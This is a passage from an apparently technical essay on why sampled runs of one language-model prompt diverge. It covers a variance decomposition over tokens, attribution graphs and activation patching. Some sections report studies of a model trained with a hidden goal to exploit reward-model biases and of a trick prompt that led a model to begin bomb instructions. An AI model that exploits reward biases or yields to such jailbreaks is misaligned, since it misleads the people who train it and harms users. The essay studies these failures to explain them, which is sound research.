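Agreement fell steadily with length in Gemma, but in Qwen3 it was lowest for the shortest runs. Part of Gemma's fall may come from the score, which tends to be higher for short sequences, but that can't explain Qwen3's rise. An instruction to take at least five actions may have pushed Qwen3 into a fixed routine. Extra steps don't necessarily make runs less alike, although longer runs went with lower agreement when Mukherjee and colleagues compared models and benchmarks without these instructions.

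In those comparisons, Qwen3-235B was the least repeatable of four models at temperature 0. Its average disagreement between reruns was 0.32, against 0.09 to 0.14 for the others. Qwen3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and its routing may contribute to the disagreement. But having experts is not enough to make a model this unrepeatable, since Llama-4-Maverick has 128 experts and its disagreement was only 0.10, about the same as that of Gemma, which has none.

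In the same study, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 lowered Gemma's agreement with its own reruns from 0.91 to 0.76, and that of another model, Sarvam-M, from 0.88 to 0.60. Sampling, rather than rounding, therefore caused most of the disagreement at the higher temperature in these fairly short runs. The agents of Bjarnason and colleagues had far more opportunities to separate, and once two runs have separated, it no longer matters whether sampling or rounding caused it. This may be why temperature 0 did so little to steady their scores.

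### Dividing the variance among the steps

All of these measurements compare texts, actions or final scores. To find out which steps matter for an outcome, we have to track the probability of that outcome through the run. Let Y be 1 if the finished run has the outcome, here a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. Then V_t is the probability, after t tokens, that Y will be 1. When the run ends after T tokens, the outcome is settled, so V_T = Y.

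Before a token is drawn, the outcome probability is the average of its possible values afterwards, weighted by the probability of each token:

V_(t−1) = Σ P(y | prefix) · V_t(prefix + y), over all possible next tokens y

A single token can raise or lower the probability of the outcome, but the expected change is always zero. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*. If the probability of failure were expected to rise at the next token, the current probability would already be too low.

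The changes over a run add up to the difference between its outcome and the starting probability:

Y − V_0 = (V_1 − V_0) + (V_2 − V_1) + … + (V_T − V_(T−1))

The variance of Y is the average of the square of this sum. Squaring it produces the square of each change and the products of all pairs of changes. The products average to zero. Take any pair, and consider all runs that share a prefix up to just before the later change. The earlier change has the same value in all of them, and the later one averages zero, so their product does too. Only the squares remain:

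Var(Y) = V_0(1 − V_0) = Σ_t E[(V_t − V_(t−1))²]

Each step thus contributes a share of the variance, and the shares add up exactly to the total. This holds even when runs differ in length, because the outcome probability stops changing once a run has ended.

In the earlier example, a model answers wrongly on 40 per cent of runs, and the variance is 0.24. Suppose that its first token has two equally likely values, and that the chance of a wrong answer is 0.7 after one and 0.1 after the other. The average is still 0.4. The first token moves the probability up or down by 0.3, so it accounts for 0.3² = 0.09 of the variance. The remaining variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in one half of the runs and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the other, an average of 0.15. The later tokens account for this 0.15, and 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24.

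The first token is a *fork*, a position where the choice of token sharply changes the probability of success. But it accounts for only 37.5 per cent of the variance in outcomes. Even a perfect explanation of this token would not show why three in ten runs on the bad branch succeed and one in ten on the good branch fail.

The formula also applies to tool results, each of which is a step with its own change in the outcome probability. If a web service times out on one run in ten, and a timeout raises the chance of failure from 0.3 to 0.8, this step contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.0225 to the variance in outcomes. Rounding errors can also count as steps if V_t is conditioned on the network's stored state as well as the text.

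For a single prompt and a yes/no outcome, the total variance is V_0(1 − V_0), where V_0 is the chance of failure, so it can never exceed 0.25. A longer run may divide the same total among more steps. Length increases the variance only if it moves the chance of failure closer to one half.

### Unpredictable tokens and decisive tokens

It is tempting to look for forks where the model is least certain of the next token. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is 0 if one token is certain and 1 for two equally likely tokens. But entropy depends only on the probabilities of the tokens, while a token's share of the variance also depends on what happens after each one. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, whose outcome probabilities differ by d, the share is

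p(1 − p)d²

The table applies this to four invented first tokens. The outcome is again a wrong answer.

| First token | Chance of a wrong answer after it | Entropy (bits) | Variance carried | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equally likely synonyms | 0.4 after each | 3 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Two equally likely methods | 0.7 or 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| A bad method, chosen on 10% of runs | 1 after the bad method, 0.33 otherwise | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
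| A fatal slip on 1% of runs | 1 after the slip, 0 otherwise | 0.08 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The choice among the eight synonyms has the highest entropy but adds no variance to the outcome, because the chance of a wrong answer is the same after each. Real runs contain many such choices. If the outcome is whether the model names Feynman's birthplace correctly, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, so the choice between them doesn't affect the outcome, even though the texts separate permanently at that point.

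In the last row, the slip has a probability of 1 per cent, and the token's entropy is close to zero. The model almost never fails on this prompt, but the slip causes every failure, so this one token accounts for all of the variance. This case matters most for rare, serious failures. A search for uncertain tokens would miss this position, and so would a researcher who looked at only a few runs.

Even on a prompt where failure is common, a rare token can contribute as much to the variance in outcomes as an evenly split choice, if its effect is large enough. With failure counted as 1 and success as 0, a token with a probability of 1 per cent that raises the chance of failure by 90 percentage points contributes about 0.008. An evenly split choice contributes the same amount if the chance of failure differs by 18 points between its two branches.

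A mistake in the text may also contribute little to the variance, because V_t already accounts for later corrections. Suppose a model normally fails on 10 per cent of runs, and a particular slip guarantees failure unless the model corrects it. If the model never does, the slip raises the chance of failure from 10 to 100 per cent. If it fully corrects the slip nine times in ten, the chance rises only to 19 per cent. The effect is then a tenth as large, and the slip's contribution to the variance is a hundredth as large. The two cases differ in what the model does later, though the wrong statement is the same and the forward pass that produced it could be too.

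The variance may also be spread over so many tokens that no single one is a fork. Suppose that each token of a 1,000-token run has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being an error that makes the run fail. About 39 per cent of runs then fail, nearly as many as in the fork example, but no position contributes more than about 0.0003 of the variance. Each failed run still has one token at which the chance of failure jumps to 1, but its position differs from run to run, and the reason for the error may differ too. A perfect account of the error in one failed run might therefore explain none of the others.

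## What an attribution graph explains about one token

Every token that turns a run towards success or failure got its probability from the forward pass before it. An attribution graph breaks that pass down into features and their effects on one another to show how the network arrived at the probability. How much the graph can explain about differences between runs depends largely on how researchers build it.

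### The features at a prefix

The sparse autoencoder is the simplest source of features. It takes the vector x that the model has computed at one layer and one position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the formula for its features as

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature, and b_pre and b_enc are constants learned during training. Multiplying a row by the vector measures how strongly the vector points in that feature's direction. The function g, traditionally ReLU, replaces negative results with zero. If the result is 3.1 for a "law" feature and −0.8 for a "cookery" feature, their entries in the list f are 3.1 and 0. A second matrix rebuilds x from the list, and training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features.

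This formula is deterministic, so runs with the same activations over a shared prefix also have the same features there. Suppose ten runs share their first 40 tokens and four later fail. A feature on these tokens may well raise the chance of failure, but it is just as active in the six runs that succeed.

A feature that is active in only some of the runs must activate after their sampled tokens first differ, so it may simply reflect which token was sampled.

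### From features to a graph

A sparse autoencoder's features describe the network's state at one point, but not how one part of that state produces another. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a transcoder, which imitates a computation. Each layer of the network consists of attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input.

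Their cross-layer transcoder imitates the MLPs of all layers together. Write x^ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ. The features of that layer have the activations

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where JumpReLU keeps any value above a threshold and replaces the rest with zero. The transcoder then estimates the MLP's output from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

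Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the MLP's true output y^ℓ, with a penalty for using many features.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their best transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of a set of test texts. To study a particular text, they run the original model on it and add an error term, y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ, at every layer and position to make up the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also fix the attention weights, and the denominators used to normalise the network's vectors, at their values from that run. The result is a *local replacement model*, whose output on that text matches the original's exactly. Because the error terms and fixed values come from one forward pass, a different text needs a new local replacement model.

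Fixing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and the "virtual weight" w_(s→t) is the sum over all direct routes from the source's output to the target's input, through the fixed attention and the residual stream. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a second feature. The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If another feature contributes −0.6 and an error term contributes 0.3, the second feature's total input is 1.7, and it is active if its threshold is lower than that.

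The researchers choose one or more candidate next tokens as targets. They compute the edges into each target's logit, then the edges into the features that feed that logit, and so on back to the tokens of the text.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If a feature then supplies half the input of a second feature, which supplies 40 per cent of the input of a logit, this path has a strength of 0.2. With the rescaled edges in a matrix M, the sum over paths of every length is

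M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)^(−1) − I

The default threshold keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the total influence on the logits. For one acronym prompt, this left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95 per cent left 236.

If the graph has several target tokens, the pruning weights each one by its probability. This helps show what the model usually does, but it makes rare mistakes harder to study. A token with a probability of 1 per cent gets a hundredth of the weight, so pruning is likely to remove the features that promote only that token. Making the rare token the sole target avoids this, but the researcher must already know which token to choose.

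### How a graph explains a choice between tokens

For two candidate next tokens a and b at a temperature of 1, the softmax formula gives

log(P(a) / P(b)) = u_a − u_b

where u_a and u_b are their logits. The graph divides each logit among the nodes that feed it, so it also divides the difference. In the earlier example, a model starts with method A in 60 per cent of runs and method B in 40 per cent, which is a logit difference of 0.41. Suppose one feature adds 0.2 to the logit of A and nothing to that of B. Without this contribution the difference would be 0.21 and the probability of A about 0.55. A feature that adds the same amount to both logits has no effect on the choice.

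Ameisen and colleagues analyse how their research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", which it gives a probability of 65 per cent. In the attribution graph, one path leads from "plays" and "sport" to basketball, football and other sports. Another path, from features for Michael Jordan, raises the score of "basketball" and lowers that of "football". The graph shows both why basketball is the most likely answer and why other sports remain possible.

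These contributions are hypotheses about the original model, which may compute its output differently from the replacement. To test them, the researchers suppress a feature in the original model and measure what changes. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Agreement was worse for effects many layers later.

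A well-tested graph can therefore explain much of the next-token distribution. If the outcome is the next token, this is most of what we want to know. An outcome determined later in the run is harder to explain.

### Two endings from one prefix

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal. Those researchers trained it on data that included fictional reports of biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, such as a supposed preference for answers that encourage people to vote. The model also began to exploit biases it hadn't been trained to exploit, such as a supposed preference for telling users to call 9-1-1, the American emergency number, when a conversation touches on law.

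A user asked a model for the top law schools. The model listed five, added a sentence about their reputation, and began a new paragraph. Lindsey and colleagues sampled 50 completions from that point at a temperature of 1. The model told the user to call 9-1-1 in 21 of them (42 per cent) and to vote in 28 (56 per cent). The remaining completion contained neither message.

They then computed an attribution graph for "Remember", the first word of the new paragraph in one of the 9-1-1 runs. Features for reward-model biases, together with law-related features, activated features that promote phrases such as "remember" and "by the way". They also activated features for reporting emergencies or suspicious activity and for voting and civic engagement.

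The graph explains why an answer about law schools suddenly changes the subject and why both messages were likely, but not why a particular run ended with the 9-1-1 message rather than the voting one. All 50 runs had the same prefix when the software drew the first word, so the graph's features, including those for emergencies and for voting, were equally active in all of them.

The reward-model features could hardly distinguish the runs because they are active in almost any conversation. The clearest of them was active in all 100 short dialogues the researchers tried. When they presented the same questions without the dialogue format, it was active in only one.

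The target of the graph also matters. Either message can begin with "Remember", so explaining that word's score is not the same as explaining the 9-1-1 message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the runs begin with "Remember", and that 60 per cent of those runs and 24 per cent of the others mention 9-1-1. The overall rate is then 42 per cent, as in the experiment. By the earlier formula, the first word contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.36² = 0.032 to a total variance of 0.244, or about 13 per cent. The rest would come from later words, each with its own forward pass and graph.

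To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the reward-model features and again sampled 50 completions. This time 6 per cent mentioned 9-1-1 and none mentioned voting. They had to sample because each message takes many tokens to write, so no single logit gives the probability that it will appear.

### The error in 50 samples

Rates from 50 samples are rough. The standard error of a rate p from n independent runs is

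√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is 0.07 for p = 0.42 and n = 50. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends from about 29 to 56 per cent for the 9-1-1 message and from about 42 to 69 per cent for voting. The sample therefore doesn't establish that the model preferred the voting message. If the two were equally likely, a gap of at least seven runs out of 49 would arise by chance about four times in ten.

Suppressing the features cut the number of runs with either message from 49 to 3, a drop far too large to be chance. But finding no voting messages in 50 runs doesn't mean that their rate is zero, as it could still be almost 6 per cent. Fifty runs are also of little use for studying rare failures, since they will miss a failure that happens once in a thousand runs about 95 per cent of the time.

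When asked for a one-line poem, the same model added a second poem about the task of writing poems in about 85 per cent of samples at a temperature of 1. Adding such a poem is another of the supposed preferences. Lindsey and colleagues computed a graph for "And", the word that began the extra poem in one run. The reward-model features contributed again, along with features for poetry. Suppressing them reduced the probability of the extra poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. The paper doesn't explain why this baseline is lower than 85 per cent. The 48 per cent may refer to the particular opening "And now", and the 85 per cent to an extra poem with any opening. If so, the probability over the next few tokens is far below the outcome probability even in this simple case.

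### What a graph can miss at a fork

The method worked in both cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose their published examples from these. A researcher explaining a failure has less choice of prompt, because the graph has to cover the prefix at which that run went wrong.

One common reason a graph is unhelpful is that it includes the information attention moves between positions but takes the attention weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options were 1776, 1945 and 1865, and the model correctly answered "B". In the graph, this answer comes mainly from features at the letter B in the question. The graph does not show why the model attended to B rather than A or C, even though that step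 determines the answer. If a model chose B on some runs and C on others, the graph would leave out the most important part of the explanation.

A later method fills part of this gap. Before the softmax, the attention score between two positions is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q is the vector at the position that receives information, x_k is the vector at the position it reads from, and W_QK is a fixed matrix. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both vectors as sums of features. Multiplying these out turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, one at each position. In the World War II example, features for a correct answer were active on the tokens of option B. They raised the attention that certain parts of the network paid to this option, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The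 researchers then tested this account by weakening these features on B and adding them to A or C.

However, because of the softmax, the attention that B receives also depends on the scores of A and C, so a full explanation of the choice has to cover the options that weren't chosen. Kamath and colleagues can compute those scores, but they have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects among them. Their method also no longer treats the MLPs as linear, because it uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders.

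Inactive features present a similar difficulty, because a graph contains only active features by default, but a behaviour sometimes depends on a feature being off. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in most of these studies, has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, we need to know what turned the "can't answer" features off. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the fictional Michael Batkin. This method requires a suitable second prompt, and it is hard to know which of the tens of millions of inactive features to look for.

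In a review of the method, researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, write that graphs explain why a model behaved one way "but not why it didn't behave a different way". They list this as an open problem. A researcher studying the point where sampled runs diverge wants to know both.

Error terms can also prevent a graph from tracing causes further back, because they feed into features but nothing in the graph feeds into them. In one case, Haiku refused a request for malware that had been typed with garbled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. Failed runs may often cause this problem, since they can contain text unlike anything in the transcoder's training data.

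### Neurons instead of learned features

Several recent projects avoid these error terms by using the network's own neurons. Arora and colleagues built circuits from the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. In one set of tasks, the model had to continue a phrase such as "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". The researchers set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the difference between the two verbs' logits remained. Circuits of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it.

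Other researchers argue that single neurons are easier to understand than the field had assumed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to summarise concisely. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and attributes much of the apparent muddle to weak tools and ordinary flaws in early network designs.

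If Arora and colleagues are right, researchers can build graphs without training a transcoder, and the graphs will be more faithful to the original network. That is a substantial improvement, but each graph will still describe a single forward pass. Arora and colleagues measure success by the difference between two next-token logits, and their method fixes the attention weights at their values for one input. Neurons, like learned features, have the same activations in every run that shares the prefix.

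Sometimes an investigator needs to explain only a single pass. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully decomposing models to nearer-term safety work, which includes finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. If a model took a harmful action in a recorded run, a graph for that action covers the text the investigator needs to explain. To find out how often the model would do the same again from an earlier point, the investigator also has to study other runs.

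### A graph for every prefix

If better tools eventually close all these gaps, a defender of circuit analysis could again argue that explaining every forward pass explains the whole distribution of runs. A perfect graph for every prefix would leave out only the random draws.

This is right in principle, at least for runs without tools or other outside inputs. The outcome of a finished run is known, and averaging backwards one token at a time gives V_0, using only next-token probabilities and the definition of the outcome.

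Another finding by Lindsey and colleagues seems to help the defender, because it shows that a forward pass can contain information about words well beyond the next one. Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". At the line break, before it had written the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". They estimated the probabilities of the final words from 500 samples per experiment, which keeps the standard error to about 2 percentage points.

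But the researchers found these features after the model had written the line, by working backwards from its last word, "rabbit", to what had contributed to it. The presence of both features at the line break doesn't show how often the line will end with each word. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

The number of prefixes is the more obvious difficulty. With just two plausible tokens at each position, a model could write about 10^301 different 1,000-token texts. A sample of runs can represent these texts, but even one run contains 1,000 prefixes. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced researcher usually understands the overall picture in a graph within one or two hours, not counting the experiments to test it. At an hour and a half each, understanding the graphs for all 1,000 prefixes would take 1,500 hours.

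AI systems might soon do this reading much faster, and many positions need no graph because the next token is almost certain and the alternatives are harmless. But neither of these extends the analysis beyond the chosen run. As *Global CoT analysis* points out, a single chain of thought shows only one path through a model's reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses a different kind of attribution graph, which links the tokens of one generated text to each other, and it has the same limit.

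Since all forward passes use the same network weights, researchers could look for mechanisms that hold for every text. Ameisen and colleagues tried this by calculating the part of each connection between features that doesn't depend on the prompt. For additions of two numbers below 100, most of these connections made sense. Across ordinary text, many of the strongest connections had no effect because they joined features that are never active together. These prompt-independent weights also omit everything that passes between positions through attention. In their review, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare a graph to an "execution trace" because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

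Even if this problem were solved and we understood exactly how the network produces every next-token distribution, we would still need to know what follows from each choice of token. An attribution graph explains a token's probability, but the probability of an outcome after that token depends on later forward passes. The graph for "Remember" would therefore be the same for any outcome we wanted to explain, such as which runs mention 9-1-1, which mention voting, or which exceed 100 words.

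Consider what happens to the outcome when a researcher suppresses one feature. The probabilities of the next tokens may change from P to P′. The later passes may change too, because they can read the altered position through attention. The total effect on the outcome probability is

ΔV = Σ (P′(y) − P(y)) · V(y) + Σ P′(y) · ΔV(y)

where V(y) is the outcome probability after token y. Take again the example in which methods A and B succeed 90 and 20 per cent of the time, for an overall success rate of 62 per cent. Suppose that suppressing a feature lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.5 and also reduces the success rate after A to 80 per cent. The overall rate falls to 50 per cent.

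Choosing A less often accounts for 7 of the 12 percentage points lost, and carrying it out less well accounts for the other 5. A graph for the first token could explain why the probability of A fell, but we also need the success rates of the two methods to convert that fall into a loss of 7 points. If both methods worked equally well, the same fall would cause no loss, though the graph could look exactly the same. The other 5 points don't appear in this graph because they arise in later passes.

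Lindsey and colleagues measured both kinds of probability in a case where a trick prompt had led Haiku to begin instructions for making a bomb. After the word "mix", the forward pass gave one chemical's name a probability of 56 per cent, but in about 30 per cent of completions from the same point, the model backed out of giving specific instructions. Once it had written the chemical's name, it was very likely to keep listing ingredients until the end of the clause or sentence. A graph can explain the 56 per cent figure, but the researchers had to continue the text many times to get the 30 per cent figure.

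Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review suggests trying targets other than logits for attribution graphs. The natural choice here would be the probability of the outcome, but no single forward pass outputs that probability as a logit, so researchers would first have to estimate it from sampled continuations.

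## What activation patching can compare between two runs of one prompt

Activation patching can transfer only differences between activations, and two runs of one prompt have none until their texts differ. After that point, a researcher could copy activations from a successful run into a failed one until the failure disappears. Patching looks better suited than an attribution graph to finding out why one run succeeds and another fails, because it compares at least two forward passes and a graph describes only one.

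### The procedure and what it measures

Activation patching uses a clean input, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a similar corrupted input, which does not. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the clean text "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris" and the corrupted text "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The researcher runs the network on both texts and stores the activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum text again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower text. If the model now favours "Paris", that activation was enough to transfer the behaviour. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else, and the researcher tries other layers and positions.

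A common metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, rescale it as

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch fully restores the clean result. If the difference is 4 on the clean text, −3 on the corrupted text and 1.2 after the patch, the score is 4.2 / 7 = 0.6. Any other measure of behaviour can take the place of the logits. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes the general template as testing whether a clean activation can restore a target behaviour.

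The procedure comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Let x be the corrupted input and x* the clean one. M(x) is the value of the chosen activation on input x, and Y(x, m) is the metric when the network reads x but the activation has the value m. The *natural indirect effect* is

NIE = E[Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x, M(x))]

where E is the average over pairs of inputs, which may vary a good deal. The total effect of changing the input is

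TE = E[Y(x*, M(x*)) − Y(x, M(x))]

In the example, the natural indirect effect is 4.2 and the total effect is 7, so 60 per cent of the effect of naming a different landmark passes through this activation.

### Before the runs separate

The two landmark texts differ from the start. For two runs of one prompt, the following premises show that patching has nothing to work with until the runs separate:

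1. Because of causal attention, two runs of one prompt have the same activations, apart from numerical noise, until the software draws different tokens.
2. A patch has an effect only if the copied activation differs from the one it replaces.
3. The network's probabilities for the next token depend only on these activations.

The first two premises imply that M(x*) equals M(x) in the formula, so the natural indirect effect is zero for every activation before the first token that differs between the runs. The last premise implies that the software drew this token from the same distribution in both runs, so only the draw can have made the runs diverge. All later differences in activations follow from this token and the tokens drawn after it.

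Numerical noise is an exception. When Zhu added the tiny differences in one run's stored state to another run with identical text, the second run reproduced the first. This patch could work before the texts differed because the two runs' activations were not quite identical. But it traces the separation to the order in which the software added some numbers, which explains a failure no better than the output of a random number generator would. An agent's runs can also separate because a tool returns different results, but the network receives these as text, so the argument still holds until they arrive.

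Patching between two different prompts can still help explain the probability of each first token, but not why two runs of the same prompt sampled different tokens.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, checked directly that such runs start from the same distribution. He sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small 28-layer model, for each of 61 prompts that invite false statements, at a temperature of 0.7. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated, meaning that they matched a list of wrong answers. The KL divergence between the two groups' average next-token distributions was zero before the first generated token and between 0.12 and 19.25 after it.

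The zero follows from the argument. Some jump is also unavoidable once the groups contain different words. Runs that continue with "Queens, New York" and "New York City" would have different next-token distributions, though both are right about Feynman's birthplace. Akarlar, however, takes the sudden jump as evidence that the model commits to a correct or false answer almost immediately.

The activations over the prompt do predict how often it leads to hallucination. Akarlar trained a *probe*, a simple statistical model that predicts something from a network's activations, on the state at the last prompt token. On prompts it had not seen, its predictions correlated at 0.78 with the measured hallucination rates. Most of that correlation came from recognising the type of prompt. Among prompts about invented people and theories the correlation was −0.05, and among prompts with a false premise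 it was −0.20. The probe estimates V_0, which is the same for all 20 runs of a prompt and so can't show which of them will fail.

### After the runs separate

One of Akarlar's prompts is "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". The model continued with "Naypyidaw" in a correct completion and with "Yangon", the former capital, in a hallucinated one. The random draw explains why a particular run names Yangon, but not why the model then describes Yangon instead of correcting itself. That depends on how the network uses the word it has just written, which patching can help explain.

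The natural indirect effect still applies if the metric is the chance of failure. In the earlier fork, the chance of a wrong answer is 0.7 after the bad token and 0.1 after the good one, so the total effect of switching to the good token is −0.6. A researcher could start from the text with the bad token and copy in one activation from the text with the good token. If the chance of a wrong answer then fell to 0.4, the natural indirect effect would be −0.3, and half of the token's effect would pass through that activation.

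To estimate each of these chances, the researcher has to continue the text many times from the same prefix, both with and without the patch. Without the unpatched continuations, the result can be misleading. In this example, three in ten runs succeed anyway after the bad token, so a researcher who patches failed runs at that token and lets them continue will see 30 per cent of them "repaired" even if the patch does nothing.

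Patching the residual stream at the first token that differs between the runs also can't show which layer matters for predicting the next token. All earlier positions are identical, so replacing the residual stream at layer 2 gives every higher layer the same input as in the other run, and the network produces that run's next-token probabilities. Replacing it at layer 25 gives exactly the same probabilities. The choice of layer can matter only for later tokens, which also read the keys and values that the layers below the patch computed at that position. To locate the effect more precisely, a researcher has to copy something smaller, such as the output of a single attention head, or patch at a later token.

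### Patching between correct and hallucinated runs

Akarlar then patched between correct and hallucinated runs of eight prompts. Each patch replaced the residual stream at one layer for the newest token, before the model continued writing. In the main experiment, he patched at the first generated token and tried every layer, with 24 trials per layer in each direction. The table gives the results of patching hallucinated runs, and its first row uses the best layer.

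| What replaced the state of the hallucinated run | Correct afterwards | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| State from a correct run of the same prompt | 33.3% | 24 |
| State from a correct run of another prompt | 12.5% | 48 |
| State from another hallucinated run of the same prompt | 12.5% | 24 |
| Nothing (a new run from the prompt) | 10.4% | 48 |

Copying a hallucinated state into a correct run led to hallucination in 87.5 per cent of trials at the most effective layer and 68.5 per cent on average over all layers. Copying a correct state into a hallucinated run corrected it in only 16.0 per cent of trials on average. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is like an attractor, a state that a run enters easily and rarely leaves.

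The controls are well chosen because they separate the effect of a correct state from that of any disturbance, but with so few trials the results are weak. The correction rate of 33.3 per cent is 8 successes out of 24 at the best of 28 layers. If the true rate were 16 per cent at every layer, the best layer would do at least this well more than half the time. The standard deviation across layers was 6.5 percentage points for correction and 9.1 for corruption, and chance alone would produce about 7.5 and 9.5. The data therefore give no reason to think any layer is special, which fits the argument that the choice of layer can't affect the next token.

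Akarlar also measured some patches more than once. The same patch at layer 20 had a correction rate of 20.8 per cent in the test of all layers, 29.2 per cent in a test of different token positions, and 12.5 per cent in a test of longer patches. Its corruption rate was 87.5 per cent in the first test and 58.3 per cent in the last. In that last test, correction rose from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent when the patch covered four tokens instead of one. He takes this to mean that escaping from a hallucination requires sustained intervention, but repeated measurements of the one-token patch differed by almost as much.

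The large gap between corruption and correction may reflect how rarely the model gets these prompts right. New runs from the prompt were correct only 10.4 per cent of the time, so up to 89.6 per cent may have been hallucinated. If a patch only made the model start again, it would appear to corrupt most correct runs and repair about one hallucinated run in ten, even if there were no attractor. The published controls cover only attempts at correction, so they don't show how often a correct run becomes hallucinated after receiving a state from another correct run. We would need that rate to test the attractor claim.

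Akarlar calls the results for the best layers exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition. He also notes that the method measures the consequences of the first fork, not its mechanism.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) also tried to locate errors by layer. It patched the residual stream from a correct run into an incorrect run, one layer at a time, and found no layer or group of layers that clearly restored the correct token. The cause may have been spread over many layers, or local but undetectable with this kind of patch.

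### Lining up runs of different lengths

When two runs first separate, they still have the same length, so their positions clearly correspond. Later, the correspondence is usually unclear. For example, one run may reach the intermediate result "84" at token 40, while the other is still explaining its method, has only a comma at that position, and reaches "84" at token 70.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, compares two answers of different lengths by truncating the stored activations and copying them position by position. This handles the difference in length, but after the shared prompt it pairs tokens that may have nothing in common except their position.

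Zhang and colleagues aligned the text instead. They studied three small models distilled from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, using pairs of questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. They let a model reason about both questions, then replaced the end of each chain of thought with a standard sentence stating the conclusion, and each answer with a standard phrase. They added meaningless padding tokens to make the corresponding parts equally long. Because these changes can alter the model's answer, they discarded pairs whose logit difference exceeded 5 in absolute value after alignment.

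Only 103 of the 200 generated pairs had answer options that were single tokens for all three models. Removing responses that were too long left 59, 67 and 22 pairs for the three models.

In one example, patching the token containing the conclusion, such as the "5", moved the normalised logit difference by up to about 0.5. This effect faded in the later layers, at about the same depth where patching the last token before the final answer began to have an effect. This suggests that the middle layers carry the conclusion from the reasoning to the answer.

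The two questions in each pair had different correct answers, so these were not two runs of one prompt. The method could be adapted to compare a successful run with a failed one by ending both with the same phrase, except for "5" in one and "6" in the other. It would then show how the answer depends on the stated conclusion. But the failed run had already gone wrong by then, probably in the middle of the reasoning, where the two runs would still not line up.

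In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) avoid matching positions by always patching into the same place. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 simple arithmetic problems, once with an example of step-by-step reasoning and once with an example of a direct answer. For each token of the reasoning, they copied the output of one attention head at a time to the position just after "The answer is" in the direct-answer run. Patching single heads had little effect, so they selected the most influential heads for each part of speech and patched them all together.

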